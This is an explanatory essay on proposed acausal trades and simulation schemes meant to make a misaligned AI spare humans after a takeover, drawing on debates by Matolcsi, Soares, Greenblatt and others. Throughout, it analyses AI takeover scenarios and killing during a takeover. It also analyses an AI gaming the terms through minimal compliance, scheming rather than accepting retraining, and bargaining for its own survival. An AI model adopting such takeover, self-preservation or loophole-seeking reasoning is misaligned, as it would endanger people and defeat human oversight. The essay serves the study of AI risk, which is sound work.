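# What an Acausal Bargain with a Misaligned AI Would Secure for Surviving Humans

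## How a bargain across branches is supposed to work

An acausal bargain with a misaligned AI is a hypothetical exchange between an AI that has taken over its world and people in another course of history where no takeover happened. The AI leaves the humans around it alive, and in return the people in the other history put some of their resources toward whatever the AI values. The two sides cannot communicate, so each acts on what it expects the other to do. Writers on AI risk have argued about versions of this idea since at least 2007, mostly on mailing lists and forums, because it bears on whether an AI takeover would kill everyone.

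### The terms

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A takeover is the point at which such an AI gains control that humans cannot win back. From then on it is called the victorious AI, and it decides what happens to the humans in its world. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which cares only about how many paperclips exist. The paperclips stand in for any aim that has no place for people. A takeover by such an AI could be deadly without malice, because the planet people live on can be turned into paperclips. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (2022) expects the AI to use up its makers because it would get more paperclips that way.

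A branch is one of the alternative courses of history that share a past and then differ. The word comes from the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, which dates back to Hugh Everett's 1957 work and holds that all possible outcomes in some way occur. The philosophers of physics Blackshaw and Franklin describe the result as countless alternative realities, some almost exactly like ours. They report that critics find this extravagant, but they do not regard it as a fringe view. The bargain does not require quantum mechanics. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on cooperation between agents that cannot affect one another, allows the disconnected parts of reality to be regions of space very far apart, so a distant civilisation much like ours would serve as well as another quantum branch.

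The measure of a branch is the weight it carries when someone adds up outcomes across branches, and it can differ from branch to branch. If an AI cares about paperclips in every branch, a thousand paperclips in a branch of measure one half add as much to its total as five hundred would in a branch of measure one.

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. The idea grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. If the players are two programs with identical code, however, neither can betray while the other cooperates. Under causal decision theory, in its usual form, an agent weighs only what its act causes, so it should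 betray even then. Under evidential and functional decision theory, the agent should also take the link between the two choices into account.

According to *Acausal trade*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, the parties to such a trade can have quite different goals. They need no direct evidence that the other exists, only grounds for giving its existence some probability. In the entry's simplified example, one agent mostly needs time and another mostly needs space. If either lands in surroundings rich in what the other needs, it works for the other, because a program that behaves this way does best across all the surroundings it might have landed in. Neither party can rely on reputation, retaliation or a court to enforce the deal. Planning to back out at the last moment gains nothing against a good predictor, which would foresee the plan.

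### The trade, step by step

Suppose humans succeed at alignment in some branches, building an AI whose goals fit theirs, and fail in others. Where they succeed, they and their descendants keep control and eventually spread across a great many stars. Some of them become payers, who offer part of what they own in exchange for the survival of humans in other branches. Where alignment fails, a victorious AI controls everything, including what happens to the spared humans, the people in its branch whose treatment the bargain is about.

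The humans giving up planets have so many that losing ten would hardly change their lives. Many of them would care much more that everyone on another Earth had died. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Dávid Matolcsi (2024) attributes the gain from the trade to human values that get less from each additional planet. He admits that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who adds up welfare wherever it occurs, because saving one planet means giving up several that could have been filled with good lives.

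The AI, conversely, controls its own branch but has no power in the payers' branch, where there will be no paperclips unless the payers make some. It can therefore gain overall by giving up a little in its own branch in return for more in theirs.

Suppose two branches have equal measure, and the AI can use N planets in its own branch. It gives up one planet to spare the humans there, and its bargaining partners in the other branch give ten in return.

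| | No trade | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Planets for the AI's goal in its own branch | N | N − 1 |
| Planets for the AI's goal in the payers' branch | 0 | 10 |
| The AI's total, weighted by measure | N/2 | N/2 + 4.5 |
| Humans in the AI's branch | dead | alive |

The AI gains the equivalent of four and a half planets. The side giving up planets also gains, provided it values the survival of those humans more than ten planets.

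The payment needed depends on the measure of each branch. Let p be the measure of the payers' branch, 1 − p the measure of the AI's branch, c the number of planets the AI gives up, and k the number it receives in return. The AI gains if pk is greater than (1 − p)c. If it gives up one planet and receives ten, it breaks even when the payers' branch has one eleventh of the measure. If their branch has a thousandth, the payers must give more than 999 planets. Now let S be the number of their own planets that the payers would give up to save the humans if the branches had equal measure. The payers gain if (1 − p)S is greater than pk. For any p, some value of k benefits both sides whenever S is greater than c. A smaller p requires a larger k, so lack of measure prevents the trade only when the payers don't have enough planets to give.

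Soares thinks the payers may well be unable to offer enough. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, he supposes that humanity is 75 quantum coincidences away from success, each with even odds. The payers' measure is then about one part in 40 billion trillion, and Soares reckons they would struggle to buy the losers a single star with all the matter they had. But the trade needs much less than a star. The Earth has roughly a three-hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass, so on the same assumptions the payers could buy the Earth alone by giving up something like a three-hundred-thousandth of their wealth, which is a lot but within their means.

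The figure leaves out the resources an AI permanently loses by starting its expansion into space later, which could far exceed one planet if sparing people slows the AI down. It also applies only to an AI that values each additional planet as much as the last. An AI with a limited goal, such as its own survival, would accept less in exchange for sparing people.

### How the payers could know what the AI did

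A payment that arrives regardless of what the AI does gives it no reason to cooperate. Soares compares an unconditional cooperator to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, which a rational player of the prisoner's dilemma will normally betray. The payers therefore have to make their payment depend on what happens in a branch they cannot observe, and they might do this in two ways.

One is prediction, in which humans who have an aligned AI use it to work out what sorts of misaligned AI a civilisation like theirs could have built, what each would want, and which would spare humans after a takeover. They then make paperclips, or whatever else those merciful AIs value, in their own branch. Soares points out that this takes a lot of guessing. Perhaps one branch in a hundred ends in paperclips and another one in a hundred in giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would have trouble working out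 what had killed people in the other branches.

The other is simulation, which Matolcsi proposes. The payers simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, let a misaligned AI take over in each, and watch what it does. If it leaves the humans alone, the payers reveal themselves and give it planets in base reality, a world that no one is simulating. This removes much of the guesswork, because the payers can examine the AI they have to reward and find out its goals. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a related formal model in which one player can simulate another by giving up some of its payoff. They suggest that being able to run an AI agent in advance could make trust and cooperation easier.

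An AI that has just taken over may be unable to tell whether it is in base reality, where sparing the humans means giving up a planet, or in a simulation run by those offering the bargain, where it would receive ten planets for sparing them. If it gives the simulation enough weight, sparing them is the better bet, so it spares them even if it is in base reality.

If the two cases are equally likely, the calculation is the same as in the table, with a 50% chance of losing one planet and a 50% chance of gaining ten. Matolcsi therefore treats the simulation story and the acausal trade as basically the same proposal, and finds the simulations easier to reason about. But the simulation version also requires the AI to commit to sparing the humans while it still can't tell whether it is in a simulation, because a much more capable successor in base reality might work out that nobody was going to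 reward it.

### From deterrence to payment

The earliest version that Matolcsi found is Rolf Nelson's, from the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson promised that if a friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to copy the rogue AI that might have arrived instead and run the copy until it believed it was about to destroy mankind. He would switch the copy off if it went ahead and let it finish its work if it relented. In blog entries that December, among them *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted a precedent in Elga's 2004 article on Dr. Evil, which concludes that a rational villain in a similar position should let himself be deterred. He also listed ways in which an AI could turn out "deterrence-proof", for instance by destroying the world before it had thought about simulations, and he judged the chance of success low but not negligible. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought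 a related idea to a wider readership as "anthropic capture", a way of controlling an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation and so tries to behave as its simulators would reward. Soares argued against all such schemes in 2022. He said that a sophisticated decision theory would not make an AI generous, that somebody would have to give it something in return, and that it would ignore threats, since an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. Matolcsi's reply of September 2024 keeps Nelson's simulations but drops most of the threat. He offers the AI planets if it complies, and if it doesn't, it may still get a server to run on.

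### What "alive" leaves open

Soares and Matolcsi disagree about whether any such trade would happen. Besides the problem of measure, Soares doubts that simulators would care about humans in particular, given everything else they could care about. He also expects an AI to recognise the real world, partly because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation that today's humans could run. In the comments he adds that the simulators might prefer to spend their wealth at home. Matolcsi answers that the simulators would be a civilisation spread across the stars and able to tamper with what the simulated AI perceives. He also thinks the relevant chance of success is that of civilisations roughly like ours, perhaps counted from two hundred years ago, rather than our own chance from today. A small minority of those willing to trade could provide enough resources. Even so, he does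 not call the scheme a sure defence, because the AI might not take simulations seriously, or might kill a great many people in its hurry to take over. Much of the disagreement is about how often civilisations like ours succeed and what very rich descendants would choose to buy, and both sides can only guess at the answers.

Assuming the trade goes through, the arithmetic still doesn't define "alive" in the table above. It could mean a reserve, where humans go on living physically, most likely on Earth, while the AI controls everything else. It could mean brain scans, assumed to be detailed enough to rebuild or run a person's mind, which the AI stores until someone wants them. It could mean uploads, which are minds run as software from such scans. The payers might even count a rescue simulation, a copy of the lost people that the payers run on their own resources without the AI having to do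 anything.

The AI has reason to choose minimal compliance, meaning whichever of these uses the fewest resources while still earning the reward. In the two-branch example, giving up one planet to spare the humans leaves the AI 4.5 planets ahead. If a store of scans takes almost no resources and brings the same ten planets, the AI ends up almost 5 ahead. A maximiser has no reason to forgo the extra half planet, even if it already owns galaxies.

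However, an AI unsure what the payers would accept might treat humans better than it strictly had to. The ten planets are worth 5 to the AI after weighting, so saving 0.5 on how it treats humans is worthwhile only if this lowers its chance of being paid by less than ten percentage points. An AI that could predict the payers precisely would provide only the lowest standard they would pay for.

That standard could be very low. At the hopeful end, Soares imagines a small asteroid, or people living as software on "a few kilograms of computronium", matter arranged for computing. He also doubts that humans could specify what they want well enough to bargain for it. Matolcsi wants people left physically alive and free on Earth, and would offer less for uploads.

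## A written price list for sparing humanity

Dávid Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes simulating AI takeovers and sets out what he would want in return for his planets. Soares had doubted that humans could specify what they want well enough to buy it. Matolcsi answers that the AI can work most of it out. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation has to predict which conduct its simulators will reward, much as it had to predict during training which answers people would approve of. This is harder because the AI has never dealt with the simulators, but he doesn't think it is very hard. He offers his terms as a hint to that AI. He doesn't expect to run the simulations himself, but he expects whoever does to have similar principles.

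The terms consist of required conduct and a schedule of payments. An AI trying to do the minimum would read them as a contract and look for gaps, so it makes sense to do the same here.

### The approved behaviour

Matolcsi uses the phrase "approved behaviour" for what an AI must do after a takeover to earn its reward. It should:

- prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI,
- otherwise not harm the humans,
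- change its own code so that it will never harm them,
- let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years,
- intervene only as far as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology, and
- do all this before it becomes able to tell whether it is in a simulation.

An AI would want to prevent rivals anyway, because a rival could take away what it has won, so those offering the bargain don't have to give it anything extra for this term. The term could also affect the spared humans more than any other on the list. For a billion years, nobody on Earth could build a machine capable of challenging the victorious AI, even one that shared human goals. To enforce this, the AI would presumably have to monitor every chip factory and data centre. Matolcsi wants it to interfere as little as possible, but the AI would decide how much interference is necessary.

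In a footnote, Matolcsi makes an exception to the ban on harm. He accepts that the AI may need to use some violence while taking over, because he doubts that the payers have enough bargaining power to prevent it, but they would pay less if the AI used violence.

Most of the protection comes from the change to the AI's code, which has to hold even after the AI has worked out that nobody will reward it. Matolcsi admits that an AI may find it hard to change its own goals reliably, since this more or less means solving the alignment problem for itself. He lets it take as long as it needs, and he thinks this probably adds little work because a sensible AI would want to solve that problem anyway before building smarter successors.

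This fits awkwardly with the deadline, because the AI has to solve a problem that its makers failed to solve without becoming clever enough to tell that it is in a simulation. The gap between those two levels of ability may be wide, but if it isn't, no AI can meet the terms in full.

He also gives examples of what would count as testing the simulation too early. The AI might build successors smart enough to recognise the simulation, or start colonising space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to model a much bigger world. It might also run experiments that take a huge amount of computation to simulate, though he doubts it could do anything that demanding without leaving the planet. An AI that starts any of this before changing its code loses the planets. An honest AI therefore has to postpone its expansion into space, which adds to what it loses by delaying.

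Matolcsi doesn't explain why he chose a billion years, which is roughly how long astronomers expect the Earth to stay habitable as the Sun gets brighter. The promise to let humans live freely on Earth may end then, but the promise never to harm them has no end date, so it is unclear what the AI would owe people afterwards. An anonymous commenter objected that someone who wants at least one Earth society to continue already has one in the payers' branch, while someone who wants as many as possible should ask for more Earths and no time limit. Matolcsi replied that the commenter was probably right, but he still wanted the deal because the common-sense part of his morality has far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions.

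Matolcsi also gives two different descriptions of what the AI should protect people from. In the approved behaviour, it steps in when humans are about to destroy themselves with a new technology. When he discusses the payments, he asks it to prevent other existential risks in general, again with minimal intervention. An asteroid would fall under the second description but not the first.

### The payments

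| What the AI does | Planets it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone | 10 |
| Leaves them alone, but kills some of them during the takeover | 10, minus an amount in proportion to the number killed |
| Permanently leaves only some human population alive in freedom | 2 |
| Kills everyone physically, but runs them as uploads | 2 and no more, if the payers' own AIs judge the uploads to be conscious much as the people were |
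| Also improves the Earth in ways that the payers approve of and the inhabitants don't really disapprove of | 10 extra |

The AI may do what it likes with its planets, except torture sentient beings there. If it wants something that the payers can't accept, they look for a substitute that it values as much. In Matolcsi's example, an AI that loves fox hunting might get thirty planets instead of ten if it agrees to hunt robot foxes, which it finds less authentic but still enjoys. For some AIs there might be no acceptable substitute, and he concedes that those AIs would have no reason to cooperate.

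Matolcsi offers the AI the basic ten planets for leaving people to get on with their lives. He wants his friends and their children to survive, and the next generation to grow up, have children of their own and keep working to make the Earth better. He doesn't ask the AI to create the best possible future, because it might produce something that people wouldn't endorse.

It isn't clear how the deduction for deaths works. If the payment for a population of eight billion falls evenly from ten planets to zero, the AI loses 1.25 planets for each billion people it kills and is down to two planets once 6.4 billion are dead. The payment for leaving some population alive then applies, so the AI could kill most of the remaining 1.6 billion without losing anything more. If the payment instead falls evenly from ten planets to two, the AI loses one planet for each billion people it kills, however many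 have already died.

On either reading, the AI would lose less than half a planet by killing everyone in the United States, about four per cent of humanity. An AI racing to take over before humans or other AIs can stop it might gladly accept that loss. If it is in base reality, it could win billions of galaxies, and raising its chance of getting them by even one in a billion is worth far more than half a planet. Matolcsi expects his scheme to protect Papua New Guinea, which the AI would have no particular reason to attack, but not the United States if bombing it would help the AI win.

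Matolcsi also doesn't give a minimum size for the "some human population" that earns two planets. A few thousand people on an island might be enough. The AI would get the same two planets for killing everyone and running all eight billion as uploads, so its choice would depend on how much it had to give up to keep a population alive. It might also keep a few thousand people alive and run everyone else as uploads. Matolcsi won't give more than two planets for uploads alone, but he doesn't mention this combination.

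"Freedom" seems to mean freedom from the AI. If a human dictator took over the reserve, an AI that left people alone would have to let him rule, since removing him might count as interference. Matolcsi hopes that people will have children but doesn't say how many, so an AI could slowly shrink the population over centuries without killing anyone. It needn't provide medicine either, although it might be rewarded for curing diseases as an improvement.

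The people also get only the Earth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated this with Soares in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks the payers could probably get humans eventual control of the whole solar system. He argues that most of the cost is in preventing the slaughter and accepting the delay early on.

The extra ten planets are for improvements, in which both the payers and the inhabitants have a say. Matolcsi's examples are ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother people much, and running a pleasant simulated afterlife for those who agree to it. He doesn't say who would speak for the inhabitants, or how many would have to object for an improvement not to count. An AI that controlled everything might also be able to influence what they objected to. As a safeguard, he tells the AI to be conservative and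 largely defer to what he and other humans of 2024 would have approved. This might frustrate people living thousands of years later, who could want things that the people of 2024 would have refused.

Matolcsi generally responds to such gaps by arguing that a capable AI could predict what the payers would object to. Much then depends on how the payers would interpret the vague terms, and on whether the AI knew their interpretation.

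### Asking for the universe back

Some AIs might want much less than a paperclip maximiser. An AI might care only about surviving, protecting its reward signal (the score it learned to seek in training), or finishing a hard but limited task. Matolcsi thinks humans could get far more than one planet from such an AI.

If the payers find an AI like this in one of their simulations, they change the approved behaviour. The AI should now build a human-aligned successor and hand over power to it. It may design the successor to protect the original AI and leave it enough room for its task. Matolcsi admits that he has no clear definition of "human-aligned", but he expects the payers to have one and the AI to be able to guess it.

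The AI's reward is a chance of surviving or of finishing its task. If it hands over power, that chance is 100%. If it only spares the humans, the chance is 50%, decided by a coin flip. If it harms them unnecessarily, the chance is at most 25%.

To see why an AI might accept, suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be in a payers' simulation or in base reality. Suppose also that in base reality it is sure to survive if it keeps power, and has a 99% chance of surviving if it hands power to a successor designed to protect it.

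| | Survival in a simulation | Survival in base reality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over power | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Spares the humans but keeps power | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Harms the humans | at most 25% | 100% | at most 62.5% |

An AI that cares only about surviving should hand over the universe, even if it doesn't think it is likely to be in a simulation. On these figures, handing over power is better for the AI than just sparing the humans whenever the chance of being in a simulation is above one in 51. If the AI had only a 90% chance of surviving under its successor, the threshold would be one in six.

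A paperclip maximiser would refuse the bargain, because it would be giving up a universe full of paperclips and the other parties couldn't offer it a bigger one.

Matolcsi saw that these terms might reward the wrong AIs. An AI that seized power and gave it back would live forever, while one that let its makers train its goals away would get nothing. So he added a rule for any highly capable AI that deliberately chooses not to scheme and lets training align it. Those offering the bargain would save a copy of the AI from before its goals changed, revive it outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed over power.

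He also tries to keep the offer from being a threat, since a rational AI might ignore threats. This is one reason even an uncooperative AI gets some chance of survival. He wants those making the offer to leave every AI they create better off for having existed. Soares objects that an AI that cares about the experiences of all its copies would do better if nobody made such offers, so a sane one would ignore them.

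Who is right seems to depend on what the AI values. Suppose there is one AI in base reality and three in simulations, and all of them refuse. Without the simulations, the one AI survives. With them, an average of 1.75 out of four survive, so there are more surviving copies, but the average chance of surviving falls from 100% to about 44%. An AI that wants as many surviving copies as possible should welcome the simulations, while one that cares about its average chance has reason to see them as a threat.

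### Rival offers

Greenblatt instead objects that humans wouldn't be the only bidders. Humans would need only a server to keep the AI alive, and in return they would get a universe. Other civilisations would want the same bargain, so they could simulate the same AI and promise it survival if it gave its universe to them instead. Greenblatt calls this "mugging" the AI, and expects bidders to keep raising their offers until there is no easy profit left. The AI's resources would end up spread among the bidders. Humans could still trade with them, but wouldn't get a universe for almost nothing.

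Matolcsi had already considered one rival to the human simulators, the AI itself. It might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own early life, and let every copy survive. A young AI would then have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations, where it didn't need to give anything up. He admitted in the post that he didn't know how to reason about this, but he thought the AI should still spare the humans, since that would take few resources and improve its chances if the simulators turned out to be human.

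After Greenblatt's comment, he agreed that the larger request would probably fail. An AI might still think of human simulators first and deal with them before anyone else, but he found this less likely than when he wrote the post. In another reply, he conceded that the AI would probably be unwise to give humans everything when others could offer similar deals. He kept the idea in the post in case someone builds an AI on which it works.

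The request to spare the Earth may be less vulnerable to rival offers. A commenter called artifex0 asked why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't also run simulations and reward young AIs for making paperclips. Matolcsi answered that he would give up a galaxy to save the Earth in another branch, and that he thinks many other people would give up as much. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one, and there is nothing on Earth that it already wants to protect. Soares still counts rival offers among the main obstacles. An AI in some other doomed branch might offer two planets' worth of paperclips for one planet's worth of staples. But such an offer conflicts with sparing the Earth only if it requires using the Earth, and the victorious AI has plenty of other planets to trade.

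### Insurance among young civilisations

Later in the discussion, Matolcsi wrote that he would emphasise insurance more if he were starting again. A young civilisation doesn't know how likely it is to align its AI, or whether its universe is large or small compared with others. It could join an acausal insurance contract with other civilisations in the same position. Those that aligned their AI and were in relatively large universes would then bail out the rest.

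Greenblatt had given Soares a simple example of such a contract. Three planets have equal measure, and the inhabitants of each believe that they have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. All three populations would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying, so they agree that any population that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the other planets in exchange for sparing the people there. The agreement raises each population's chance of survival from one in two to seven in eight, because they die only if all three lose control.

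If the three planets always succeeded or failed together, the agreement wouldn't save anyone, and Soares thinks failures probably are strongly correlated. He also doubts that more competent civilisations would let humanity join. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a throat tumour who wants to share other people's cancer insurance. They would refuse, even if he argued that everyone should have joined before looking. Greenblatt replied that one would want to join at the age of ten, before taking up smoking. He also thinks the pool could consist of civilisations that look about as competent as ours. Even if alignment were very hard, he would expect more than one in a thousand of them to keep control, which he thinks would easily be enough to cover the others.

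The part about the size of the universe is weaker. Matolcsi suggested that civilisations in big universes could rescue those in small ones, in the hope that someone in a still bigger universe would do the same for them. He recognised that this fails once everyone knows how big universes tend to be, because those in the biggest would have nobody in a bigger universe to rescue them. They would have to help out of charity, or because of a contract they had joined before they knew. Greenblatt accepted that competent civilisations could insure less competent ones, but he didn't think the version based on size would quite work, since rescuing people in branches with more measure would take more resources.

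If strangers join the bargain, the parties buying humanity's survival may not be human, and they may have a different idea of what that survival requires. Soares suspects that aliens might buy each person "freedom and a wish-budget", and that many people wouldn't survive having their wishes granted. Matolcsi's list is at least conservative on this point. He expects the scheme to look much the same in practice under either description.

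As with other insurance, people who turn out not to need a rescue have to give up resources for those who do. But they do so only after they know they are safe, and Matolcsi worries that he might then lose interest. A million years from now, with his friends alive and well, ten planets for one could look like a poor deal. He therefore wanted to commit in advance. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, advised against it because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways that nobody yet understands. He suggested promising only to think the argument through later and to go ahead if it still seemed good. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, a rival to the causal and evidential theories, didn't see how anyone today could bind their future self. He pointed out that an adult who swore as a child to spend any fortune on comic books would just ignore the promise.

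Matolcsi thought such a promise might hold if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune, but in the end he made a weaker one. He promised to argue for the scheme, and to spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, provided that humanity wins, he is alive to see it, and no serious new objection has come up.

### How much to pay

Matolcsi says the figure of ten planets is made up. The simulators would choose the number of simulations and the size of the reward so that the AI would think it was more likely than not in a simulation, and would gain much more than it lost by sparing the Earth.

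Greenblatt agrees with most of the post but thinks this exact scheme probably wouldn't work, because the level of payment is wrong. A price per simulation means little without knowing the number of simulations. To an AI that simply maximises its expected number of planets, a million simulations paying ten planets each are worth the same as one simulation paying ten million. Greenblatt therefore considers the total payment, and guesses that the payers would get decent results by spending about a ten-millionth of everything they own. If eight billion people shared the reachable universe equally, that would be the combined share of 800 people.

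That total covers what an AI does once it has almost complete control. Greenblatt thinks it would take much more to change how the AI takes over, or to make it hold back while competing closely with other AIs. The deduction for deaths during the takeover is therefore probably the item on Matolcsi's list that falls furthest short of what is needed.

He expects the payers to eventually find a better method, which might be to predict AIs using less computation than simulating them would take, as part of a wider programme of acausal trade. Matolcsi partly agrees, but he doesn't want to rely on the AI having a sensible decision theory. An AI that has only just taken over might dismiss an abstract argument about trade between branches and still worry that it is in a simulation. Running a great many simulations takes few resources compared with the rewards, so he would run them anyway.

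Greenblatt also sees a problem with timing. An AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet predict well what the payers will do. The approved behaviour makes this worse, because the AI must commit before it becomes much smarter. If its early choices don't depend on what the payers would do, the payers have no reason to pay for those choices. A published list helps a little, since even an AI at this early stage could read it, and Matolcsi gives this as his main reason for writing the post. Greenblatt thinks a binding and well-specified commitment from humanity could work, but that other branches or aliens would have to make similar commitments for people here to survive.

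## Humans left living on Earth

The ten planets on Matolcsi's list are for leaving people on Earth while the AI takes everything else. Most people probably picture this arrangement when they hear that an AI might spare humanity. Besides not killing people, the AI has to keep Earth habitable while an industry far larger than today's grows up around it, and keep wars and rival AIs away from the people there.

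### What the Earth needs

People on a reserve would need sunlight for as long as the reserve lasts. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, called a Dyson sphere, and it would have to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ of the 4 × 10²⁶ watts that the Sun gives off, or one part in two billion. The AI would also have to keep the collectors' own heat from warming the planet. Both demands would be small for an AI that could travel between galaxies, since Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach.

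An AI's industry would probably ruin the climate long before it blocked the sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth matter much more here than a Dyson sphere. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. If an AI doubled that seven or eight times with reactors on the ground, the waste heat alone would reach about one per cent of incoming sunlight and warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After fourteen doublings, the factories would give off as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun. An AI whose industry doubled every month would reach that point in a little over a year.

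At some point, the AI has to stop using the Earth as its main factory and keep growing elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that an AI would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future if it had to start from a planet that it couldn't convert into an ideal base.

Greenblatt disagrees. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which his employer, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published in September 2025, he says that keeping people physically alive would very likely slow the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would also cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He would guess hours or days if AI progress is as abrupt as Soares and his colleagues expect, which he finds implausible.

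These delays are short because the AI's industry would be growing exponentially. Suppose the AI moves into space and starts there with a hundredth of the industry it had on Earth. It would catch up after about seven doublings, or about seven months if its industry doubles every month. Faster growth would ruin the Earth sooner, but it would also shorten the delay.

The AI could save more time by keeping only the people alive and not preserving the Earth. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that it might build at full speed on Earth until it has enough industry to make shelters. It would then move everyone into them, pausing if environmental damage would otherwise kill people who are still outside, and finish its expansion with the population sealed in. He thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact and doing more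 of the growth in space would take longer, but he expects a delay of less than three years and probably less than one.

### What a late start costs

A delay of months matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, even at the speed of light. Ord calculates that a civilisation leaving now could affect a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year (after adjusting for the expansion of space), and the volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, so each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the sphere, or roughly three galaxies, out of reach.

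Ord was writing about human civilisation, and he concluded that it had little reason to hurry. A delay of a million years would put only 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 50 million years would put 1% out of reach. The percentages are much the same for spacecraft travelling well below the speed of light.

But three galaxies a year is also thousands of stars every second, so the AI would lose less by leaving humans the whole Sun for ever than by being delayed a thousandth of a second. Nearly all of the AI's loss from keeping a reserve therefore comes from the first months or years, and giving up the sunlight and the planet adds almost nothing. Greenblatt makes the same comparison, but only for an AI that is patient and does not prefer resources close to home.

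The loss could be larger if other civilisations are expanding towards us, because they would take whatever the AI was too late to claim. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have conquered the Earth already. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its territory. This figure is rough, since the AI would lose about one part in 33 million if rivals at that distance surrounded it and everyone set out at the same time and speed. It would lose less if its neighbours were farther away in some directions.

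| Estimate | Share of reachable resources | Galaxies, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: one year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | about 3 |
| Matolcsi: one year's delay, with rivals expanding | at most 1 in 100 million | at most 200 |
| Christiano: everything an AI gains by killing humans | 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion | 0.02 to 20 |
| Greenblatt: keeping the Earth intact | probably less than 1 in a billion | fewer than 20 |

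Ten planets would fall far short of covering any of these. Matolcsi recognises this and says the payers should find out how much a simulated AI expects to lose from the delay, then promise it significantly more. He believes enough people alive today care about their families' survival to raise one part in ten million of the reachable universe, or about 2,000 galaxies. In the two-branch example, 2,000 galaxies would cover a year's delay at his ceiling if the payers' branch had more than one eleventh of the measure. At Ord's rate, about one five-hundredth would be enough. Greenblatt was a little more optimistic in 2024, when he guessed one part in 100 million of expected resources would be enough to stop the AI from killing people.

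Sparing people might not delay an AI at all. Matolcsi thinks a sensible AI would solve its own alignment problem before sending out probes anyway. If this took two years and the AI could build its factories on Mars in the meantime, it would lose nothing by leaving the Earth alone until then.

Some AIs would lose far more from the same delay. Greenblatt mentions an AI so impatient that waiting a month would lose it more than a millionth of everything it values. He adds that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI gains less from the distant future and has more reason to accept a deal from humans beforehand. He also considers several AIs that are racing one another and can't coordinate. In a race, an AI's loss depends on how far it falls behind its competitors. If every AI's industry doubles each month and one of them pauses for a month to build shelters,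 it ends up with half the industry it would otherwise have had, while the others lose nothing. Whoever compensates that AI would have to make up for the loss of a large part of its future or get all the AIs to agree to pause together.

A few readers objected that even a tiny fraction is an enormous amount. One pointed out that a single galaxy holds a hundred billion stars, so an AI with only a slight liking for humans would take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cares enough to give up a fixed share of what it owns, however much that is. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the AI will be kind, but it matters less for a trade. The AI doesn't have to like humans at all, because its trading partners give it galaxies to replace the ones it loses.

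### Whether living people put the AI at risk

Habryka also has an objection that doesn't depend on lost galaxies. He accepts that sparing people might be a small sacrifice once an AI can guarantee its victory, although he thinks it would still be too large to be worthwhile. Before then, he says, much of the sacrifice lies in the risk that the AI will lose. During each extra year it spends working around humans, somebody might build a hostile AI or an asteroid might strike.

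Even a small danger on Earth can give an AI reason not to wait. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised a civilisation's chance of surviving to launch by one part in five billion. Conversely, if an extra year on Earth carries more than a one-in-five-billion chance of losing everything, an AI's expected loss from that danger is greater than the three galaxies it would lose to the expansion of the universe. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, so an AI that couldn't deflect one would have an expected loss from such asteroids about fifty times as large as its loss from expansion.

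Another commenter answered Habryka with an earlier estimate of Christiano's, which covers this danger as well as the delay. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources on security. He makes an exception for weaker AIs, for which killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict.

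Habryka and Christiano seem to be mostly describing different stages of an AI's rise to power. An AI that has just seized power with a few data centres and some hijacked weapons has good reason to fear eight billion people. A few years later, with factories across the solar system, it could watch everyone on Earth with a tiny fraction of its equipment. The bargain is at risk of failing if the AI has to decide what to do with the humans while it is still weak.

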